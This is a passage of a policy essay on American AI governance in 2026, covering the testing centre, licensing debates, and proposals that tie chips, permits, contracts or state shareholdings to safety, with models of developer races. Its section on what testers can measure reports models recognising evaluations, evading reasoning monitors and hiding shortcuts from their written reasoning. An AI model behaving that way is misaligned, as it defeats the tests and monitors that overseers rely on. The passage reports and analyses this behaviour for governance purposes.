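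The FTC was already investigating AI companies that autumn. Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that the agency used its authority over unfair or deceptive practices to seek evidence from executives. That authority could make a voluntary promise partly enforceable. It could also lead companies to promise less, because the FTC can't accuse them of breaking promises they never made.

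The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the accord leaves open the possibility that the government will eventually put its measures into law. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed a voluntary commitment by the White House and leading AI companies as a path towards a self-regulation standard, but thought it left other questions unanswered.

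One model for such a body is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects them and can expel them. It works because federal law requires most brokers to join and a public agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, can overrule it. An AI body without a similar law could not compel anyone to join or stay. Its largest members might also write standards that suited them and burdened newer rivals.

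### The task force and the testing centre

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of the new task force, which he calls the Super Intelligence Force. Clayton previously chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, so he knows self-regulation in finance well. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among the members. The Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office are also members.

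According to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the group reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Its job is to keep America ahead in AI and to protect Americans' interests. Its seniority should help agencies act together, but if a dangerous test result threatened the American lead, the same few people would have to choose between these two aims.

They would depend on technical staff to tell them about such a result. The civilian staff who do this work are at a Commerce Department centre that began as Biden's AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and later the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It evaluates advanced models and has a role in the new framework, but the June order leaves the decision on covered models to the NSA.

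The centre is small and unstable. The Associated Press reported in November that it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). At the prices in South Korea's model contest, $10 million would rent 1,000 advanced chips for about two months. In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

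Two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff, told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had earlier described a more formal change. Citing the news site The Information, it said that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre and have them report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre.

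Critics fear that the White House could change or suppress the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

It is reasonable to hope for more attention, because a tester whom the president's advisers know is harder to ignore. But staff who report informally to the White House would face the same conflict as Japan's NISA when their results are unwelcome. Nobody has explained why publication ended, so I worry less about what that proves about interference than about what it prevents.

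 Without published reports, outsiders cannot compare the centre's results with what developers claim, or notice if its conclusions become gentler.

### Licence, request or law

Critics on both the left and the right have described the new arrangement as a licensing system. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls the framework voluntary "in name only". *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reaches a similar conclusion based on the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6.

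They are right about the pressure, but a licence usually comes with published criteria, a decision the applicant can read and a way to appeal. American developers in 2026 had few of these protections, though they faced much of the pressure of a licensing system.

Some opponents want officials to do less. An opinion article in RealClearMarkets (2026) supported honest and truly voluntary cooperation on cybersecurity but warned the White House not to turn the order into regulation. Stratfor thinks that limits on release and export threaten to slow American innovation and help Chinese developers sell competing models. Delay has real drawbacks, especially for companies and hospitals that could use a better model to defend themselves. But briefly delaying a model with unusual hacking skills can give them time to repair their systems, which is the purpose of the trusted partner stage.

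The best argument for the current approach is that the NSA can change its threshold as soon as models improve. Thirty days is also far shorter than Japan's reactor reviews. The NSA's flexibility would be more valuable if officials used it within published rules, which would let them update the tests without leaving developers to guess how the process works.

Some supporters of the voluntary framework still want a statute. In *Beware of Today's Executive Order on AI Vanishing Without Legislation*, Steidler expects the framework to do good but warns that other developers will eventually avoid it and that a later president could revoke it, as Trump revoked Biden's data centre order.

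Congress had several proposals to consider. A House bill cited by the Congressional Research Service, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment. A discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, covers transparency, assessment and security testing for frontier models.

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed a stricter system in October. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) describes a plan for NIST to write enforceable standards covering cyberattacks, chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of human control. Developers could release a covered model only after an independent audit confirmed that it met the standards. Open-source models would have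 their own standards, whereas the White House framework would reportedly exempt the cheaper ones. Cantwell's plan would fill most of the gaps in the June order, although tests for loss of control are still immature.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), strong AI legislation has become much more likely, but Trump would still have to sign it unless two-thirds of each house voted to override his veto. The House bill lapses when the current Congress ends in early January, so its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

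## Proposals to tie compute, land, contracts or capital to safety practice

A new American safety law may still be some way off. Some authors have proposed that a government instead attach conditions to things AI developers want from it. Money looks like a weak incentive because the leading developers can raise so much privately. Permission that only the state can give, such as the right to buy large numbers of advanced chips, could be a much stronger incentive and would cost the public little.

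| What the state gives | What it asks | How it checks |
|---|---|---|
| **Right to buy advanced chips in bulk** | Risk assessments, security, tests before release | Usage reports, data centre audits, independent testers |
| **Faster permits and grid connections** | Security for the site and the model weights | Site inspections |
| **Government contracts** | A recognised safety evaluation | The evaluators' report |
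| **Protection from some lawsuits** | A higher standard of care | Private certifiers under state supervision |
| **Probably goodwill and contracts** | About 5 per cent of the company's shares | No safety check proposed |

### Why cheaper compute can raise the risk

A government might assume that developers with more compute would spend more of it on safety. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, use a mathematical model to show that this can go wrong. In the model, two or more developers race to build a powerful and possibly dangerous AI system. Each buys compute at a price r and divides it between performance (Xp) and safety (Xs). Performance improves its chance of winning, while safety lowers the chance of a disaster that would hurt everyone. The results are

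p = B × Xp^β

s = A × Xs^α × p^(−θ)

where p is performance and s is the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster. If s is 9, the odds are nine to one, or a 90 per cent chance of safety. A and B measure how productive each kind of research is, and α and β how quickly it improves with more compute. The important term is θ, which measures how much harder safety becomes as the system gets more capable.

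A developer's chance of winning, q, is its share of everyone's total performance. The winner gets a prize worth 1 if no disaster happens, and a disaster costs each developer D. A developer therefore tries to maximise

u = σ × q − (1 − σ) × D − r × (Xs + Xp)

where σ is the chance that no developer causes a disaster.

If cheaper compute lets a developer use c times as much for both purposes, its odds of safety are multiplied by c^(α − θβ). The odds therefore improve if θ is less than α/β and worsen if θ is greater. Jensen and colleagues find the same threshold when identical developers choose how to split their compute.

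In a hypothetical example, two developers each start with odds of nine to one and receive four times as much compute, with α and β both 0.5. The example assumes that they keep the same split between safety and performance, which real developers might not do.

| | Odds of safety for each developer | Chance that neither causes a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| **Before** | 9 to 1 | 81% |
| **After, if θ = 0.5** | 12.7 to 1 | 86% |
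| **After, if θ = 2** | 4.5 to 1 | 67% |

Requiring developers to use a fixed percentage of their compute for safety would not solve this. Suppose θ is 2 and a developer uses 10 of its 100 units of compute for safety. If the state raises the developer's total to 400, the developer would have to use about 106 units for safety, or 27 per cent, to remain as safe as before.

A developer can also divert a subsidy meant for safety, because the same chips can run safety or performance work. Suppose the state gives this developer 10 units of compute that it must use only for safety. The developer can comply and move its own 10 units of safety compute to performance. Total safety compute then stays the same, while performance compute rises from 90 units to 100. With θ at 2, the odds of safety fall from 9 to 1 to about 8.1 to 1. An auditor would have to check all of the developer's computing to notice.

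It also matters which developer the state helps. Helping one that is somewhat more worried about safety than its rivals can backfire, since the rivals may take less care over safety to keep up. A very large subsidy to a single developer works better in the model, because the others can no longer compete and the favourite is free to be careful. But this would leave the state with one national champion, which it would find as hard to punish as South Korea found the largest chaebol. The result also assumes that better performance benefits a developer only by improving its chance of winning.

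Jensen and colleagues tested these claims at many combinations of parameter values but did not prove them, and nobody knows the real value of θ. They leave to later research the important case in which a developer promises a certain level of safety in return for cheap compute. Their results are therefore a good argument against unconditional subsidies but provide much less evidence about conditional support.

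### Advanced chips for supervised developers

A government could decide who may buy chips instead of making them cheaper. Belfield (2024) proposes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that only developers who accept official oversight should be able to gather enough advanced chips to train a frontier model.

Oversight would become stricter in stages. At first, a developer would notify the government before a large training run. Later, it would submit a risk assessment or a structured argument that the run was acceptably safe. It would also protect its model weights to an agreed standard. Belfield cites a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND, and wrote in 2024 that no company had yet reached the third level, which would probably stop criminal gangs but not a hostile state.

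Auditors would receive anonymised reports on how chips in the largest data centres were working. One suggested method, which would not require auditors to see the developer's data, is to send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not respond in time may be busy with an unreported training run. Finally, independent testers would examine the model, and regulators could refuse its release or require more safeguards.

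This resembles MITI's control of foreign currency, because even a rich firm could not use its own money to avoid the ministry. V in the compliance inequality would be most of a developer's future business, though the state would spend almost nothing beyond inspection. Regulators should also be fairly good at detecting violations, since Belfield expects they would need to watch only five to ten large companies.

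Export controls already limit which foreigners can buy advanced chips, but restricting domestic buyers would probably require Congress to pass a new law. The proposal also works only while frontier models need huge amounts of compute. Belfield accepts that better algorithms, or training spread across many smaller sites, would weaken the case for it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, show how a compute threshold can miss a capable model. OpenAI's small model o1-mini, released in 2024, outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics, but its training almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations, the level at which most proposed rules would begin. Developers could also deliberately keep models just below the threshold, partly because there are many ways to count training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead cover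 any company that spends more than a set amount on AI research each year. A chip rule could use the same test, which would stop a large developer from escaping oversight by training several smaller models.

### Fast permits for secure data centres

A government could also take the more modest step of approving data centres and grid connections faster if developers agreed to secure them, as Biden's revoked data centre order would have done on federal land. In a hypothetical example, if a data centre will earn $4 billion a year and a fast permit lets it open nine months earlier, the permit is worth about $3 billion to its owner, while the state pays only for some extra officials.

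Security is a good condition to attach to a building permit, because inspectors can check locks, guards, staff vetting and network equipment before the building opens. A requirement to test models is harder to enforce this way, because the developer will keep training new models there for years after it has the permit. Yokohama had the same difficulty with existing power plants, which no longer needed anything from the city. The state could keep some influence by granting an operating licence that expires every two years, or by leasing the land.

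If a fast permit is a valuable reward for AI developers only because ordinary permits are slow, officials who want to keep their influence have a reason not to speed up the ordinary ones. Hospitals, housing and power lines could then wait longer for permits so that AI developers have something to bargain for. It would be better to reward developers only with things that are scarce anyway, such as grid capacity in a crowded region.

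### Contracts and protection from lawsuits

Governments can also refuse to buy from developers that skip testing. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that federal agencies ban from government computers any frontier system that has not undergone a recognised safety evaluation. For sensitive work, agencies would also stop buying products that rely on unevaluated frontier models. Evaluators would assess the system as customers use it, with its safeguards, rather than the bare model.

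OpenAI's proposal would be easy to administer because an agency would only have to ask for an evaluation report. But a developer could meet the condition with poor results, because OpenAI does not propose a pass mark. This would be like paying for a scrubber without asking how much sulphur dioxide it removed. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the rule, because the government's testing centre already evaluates its models and the rule would shut out some of its competitors' models.

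OpenAI also wants the centre to evaluate the most capable models before public release, once it has enough staff. The centre could recommend changes but not block a release, and a developer could go ahead without penalty if the centre missed its deadline. A deadline protects developers from delays like the one that kept Japan's reactors idle. But developers would benefit if the centre remained as understaffed as it is now, and they might lobby for strict evaluation in principle while doing little to help fund it. A safer rule would let the developer release the model only to a limited group until the evaluation was finished.

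*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes offering developers legal protection instead of business. The government would authorise several private bodies to certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Certification would be optional, but a certified developer would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits by injured people seeking compensation) over customers' misuse of its model.

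Developers cannot easily buy this protection from lawsuits, and it is worth more to larger companies because they have more to lose in court. But people harmed by a model can no longer sue the company that made it, so the exchange is worthwhile only if certification prevents more harm than the fear of lawsuits would have.

Ball wants certifiers to compete so that better methods can emerge, and his proposal includes safeguards against a race to the bottom. A developer that can choose its certifier will be tempted to choose a lenient one. The government could reduce this risk by assigning certifiers at random, or by making a certifier pay part of the damages when a developer it approved causes serious harm.

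### A 5 per cent state holding

In the summer of 2026, American officials discussed the reverse exchange, in which developers would give something to the state. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher 2026) quotes Trump describing a plan under which "pieces could be given to the American public". White House officials had reportedly discussed the plan with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for more than a year.

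*OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the stake suggested in July was 5 per cent. At the valuations of the time, a stake of that size would have been worth $42.6 billion in OpenAI and $48.25 billion in Anthropic. The talks were at an early stage, and the plan might have needed approval from Congress.

The Trump administration had already taken shares in companies in several industries, including chipmaking, mining and quantum computing. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) notes that companies often gave these shares in return for federal money that originally came with no ownership claim.

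An AI developer's reason for giving shares away is less obvious. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, Sebastian Mallaby argues that investors would take a state holding as a sign that the government was on Altman's side and would make sure that OpenAI won contracts. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, similarly suggests that a small public stake could hurt a company less than antitrust action or a public backlash. If they are right, developers would be giving up shares in return for favourable treatment, which might include avoiding safety testing.

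The government would have a large conflict of interest. If a bad test result delayed a model and OpenAI lost a tenth of its value, the public's shares would lose about $4.3 billion, more than 400 times the annual spending of the government's testing centre. Huddleston and DeHaven (2026), in *Government Ownership Isn’t the Answer to AI Anxiety*, warn that a regulator may hesitate to enforce rules that reduce the value of a company the state partly owns. They also doubt that such a deal could be voluntary, since the same government controls contracts, antitrust cases and permits.

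Kalash would put the shares in a public fund separate from any ministry that regulates or buys AI. The fund would have few or no votes, and the company would get no exemption from safety rules, lawsuits or competition law. This would reduce the conflict of interest, although a president would still know what the shares were worth. It would also leave the state, as a shareholder, with no say over safety.

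Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time tax that would take half the shares of the largest AI companies. The government would use its votes and board seats to block harmful decisions. This would give officials influence, but Huddleston and DeHaven think it would probably violate the constitutional ban on taking private property without compensation. A government with that much control could also use it for purposes other than safety.

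A better arrangement might give the state influence over a company without a share of its profits. When Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel, the American government received a "golden share", which lets it veto factory closures and certain other decisions. A golden share in an AI developer could carry only the right to stop the release of a model that independent testers had not examined. It would pay no dividend, so officials would not lose money by using it. The state could ask for one in return for chips, land or legal protection. Kalash similarly proposes that companies receiving public compute or energy provide safety testing and keep copies of their safety documents with a third party.

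### Soft nationalization

Some analysts see all these measures as parts of "soft nationalization", a process in which a government gains more and more control over private AI developers without buying or seizing them. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, from the summer of 2026, describes three stages. The government first uses reports and evaluations to see what developers are doing. It then requires permission for some activities, such as large training runs or the release of weights. Finally, it brings developers into its own operations through classified work, dependence on defence contracts and priority access to chips and power. Outright nationalization would become a serious option only if these measures failed or a crisis occurred.

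The argument for these proposals is that AI developers and the government depend on each other. Developers need the government's help with chips, power, permits, contracts and foreign markets, and the government wants their best models for defence and intelligence. Taking over a company would raise difficult questions about compensation, patents and the constitution, so officials have good reason to prefer indirect control.

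This describes American policy in 2026 quite well, but more government control doesn't necessarily mean more safety. A government that depends on a model for cyber operations may want to keep it running even when testers are worried. The Cairo Review points out that unpredictable restrictions on American models make Chinese open models more attractive to foreign customers. Published conditions that applied to every developer would do less of this damage than emergency decisions about a single model.

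A company that rents out computing power can see things that a ministry cannot, which raises the chance of detection (d). Amazon's cloud business, for example, reportedly alerted officials to the problem with Claude Fable 5 that led to the model's suspension. But some cloud companies also develop models themselves, so they might be quicker to report a competitor than a partner.

### How much leverage a government has

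Anthropic raised about $81 billion in its initial public offering in November 2026, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). South Korea's planned $3.5 billion frontier programme equals about 4 per cent of that amount, and the American government's payment for its Intel shares equals about 11 per cent.

Even these figures overstate what public money can achieve, because V is only the difference between the state's offer and the developer's next best option. If the state lends $3.5 billion at 3 percentage points below the market rate, the developer saves $105 million a year. If the state buys shares at the market price, a developer that could have sold them to someone else gains almost nothing.

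Suppose d is 0.5 and w is 0.8, as in the first example of the compliance inequality. The threat of losing the loan can then get a developer to accept compliance costs of up to $42 million a year. If delaying a model costs the developer $10 million a day, that is enough for about four days of extra testing. A $3.5 billion grant would be enough for 140 days, but voters might object to giving so much to a company that has just raised $81 billion. Public money should work better on smaller developers, which have fewer other sources of funding.

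Some inputs are much harder to replace with money:

- **Permits and power.** A developer can build its own power station, but it needs permission for that as well. It could also go to another state or country, at the price of some delay.
- **Chips.** American developers can buy them freely if they can pay. The United States has far more influence over foreign developers that need a licence to import them.
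- **Classified knowledge.** OpenAI lists secret intelligence, expertise on biological and nuclear weapons, and secure computers among the things that no company can replicate. Testers need these to judge some of the worst risks. But a government that withheld them would leave a dangerous model less well tested, so the threat is not very credible.
- **Government custom.** Losing it hurts, but a large developer can survive. Anthropic's share sale succeeded less than two months after the appeals court ruled for the Pentagon.

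The state therefore has the most influence when a developer wants to build or expand, and the least over a rich company that already has its chips, site and private customers. Since the leading developers are still expanding quickly, a government that wants conditions on new data centres would do better to set them soon.

### What testers can measure

Even a strong incentive for safety depends on a reliable way to measure it. Safety tests rely on a model behaving afterwards as it did in the test, which became harder to believe in 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations and in some tests was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning, according to the system card quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

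Penalising bad behaviour can also hide it. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), Google describes a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The model openly discussed shortcuts 61 per cent less, but the share of its shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Anyone who judged the model by its written reasoning would have greatly overestimated its improvement.

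A government that paid developers for good test results could lead them to cause the same problem deliberately, by training their models until the warning signs disappeared even if the danger remained. Suppose a test fails 60 per cent of careless developers and wrongly fails 20 per cent of careful ones. With V at 100 and w at 0.8, the support can secure compliance that costs up to (0.6 − 0.2) × 0.8 × 100 = 32. If models learn to behave well whenever they recognise a test, the failure rates might change to 25 and 15 per cent, and the figure would fall to 8.

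Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that experts still disagree about which properties of a model are dangerous and how to measure them. They think regulation should mainly gather evidence for now. This suggests rewarding developers for giving testers access and acting on what they find, rather than for good results.

These conditions make developers less likely to release a model without checking whether it is safe, and they give officials the information they need to write better tests. Meeting the conditions does not prove that a model is safe.

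### Races between developers

A careful developer may still lose to a careless one. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three developers racing from AI that automates programming for AI research to AI that surpasses experts in every field. Each gains from arriving first but bears only part of the danger its speed creates. At full speed, the race takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Gan takes both figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats them as illustrative.

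In this model, developers normally use 5 per cent of their compute for safety research. If all of them must use 25 per cent, the chance of catastrophe falls to 53.6 per cent. If they instead follow a common limit on the share of compute used for capability research, the race takes 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1 per cent. When only one developer slows down, its rivals slow down less than it does, and much of the benefit is lost.

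The exact numbers depend heavily on the assumptions, including that safety research keeps making progress while capability research slows, but the comparison is still useful. Conditions on safety spending would help, but each developer would have the same reason to hurry. A grant to one company can't change that, while a rule on chips or power could limit the pace of every developer that needs them.

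The timing of such a rule may matter. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses two competing firms that can each pause or race while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. When the firms are level, both pause unless their technology is too far ahead of safety knowledge, in which case both race. If real firms behave this way, they will accept limits most readily before their technology gets far ahead.

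Punishment can also make a race more dangerous. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. A game is weak evidence about how company boards behave, but the result fits the model by Jensen and colleagues, in which a lagging developer neglects safety to catch up. A government that takes away some of a developer's chips could therefore make the developer less careful. The government should restrict what the developer may release at the same time, or remove enough compute that the developer can no longer compete at the frontier.

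### Relocation, weak officials and the case for a statute

A developer that dislikes one country's conditions could move its training to another. Kalash notes that Gulf states are building AI with their sovereign wealth, so a developer might also find new funding there. Belfield proposes limiting such moves by controlling chip imports. An international agency would inspect each country's rules, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites, and only countries that met its standards could import advanced chips.

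This could work because very few companies make such chips. However, the agency would take years to set up, and China is trying to make its own chips. In the meantime, the United States could attach the same safety conditions to export licences for chips going to foreign data centres, which would make moving abroad less attractive.

Officials may also lack the skill to judge what developers tell them, since companies can pay experts far more than governments can. A condition that nobody can check becomes a formality, so there is good reason to begin with a few simple conditions and to offer testers good salaries before giving them more to do. The lack of skill is a weaker reason for doing nothing, because officials learn partly by examining models, and they need access to do that.

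The remaining objection is that a law would be simpler. Ball and Ramakrishnan want a statute that covers large AI developers directly. Such a law would apply even to companies that sought nothing from the state, and a minister could not quietly drop its requirements when negotiating the next contract. Taxpayers would also not have to pay rich companies to be careful.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies an AI model to competing businesses and may spend too little on safety because it doesn't receive the full benefit. A legal minimum raises its spending, but a very strict one can do harm by driving the company out of the market. Subsidies also raise spending, at public expense. The analysis covers ordinary errors such as bad advice and deliberately leaves out catastrophes. If a company cannot afford to prevent a catastrophe, driving it out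 of frontier development may be the right result.

For the largest developers, then, a statute is the better way to set minimum standards. Conditional support is more useful for asking a company to go beyond them, for instance by giving testers months of access or sharing its safety research with competitors. It can also start sooner, since an agency about to renew a contract or lease can ask for testing without waiting for a new law.
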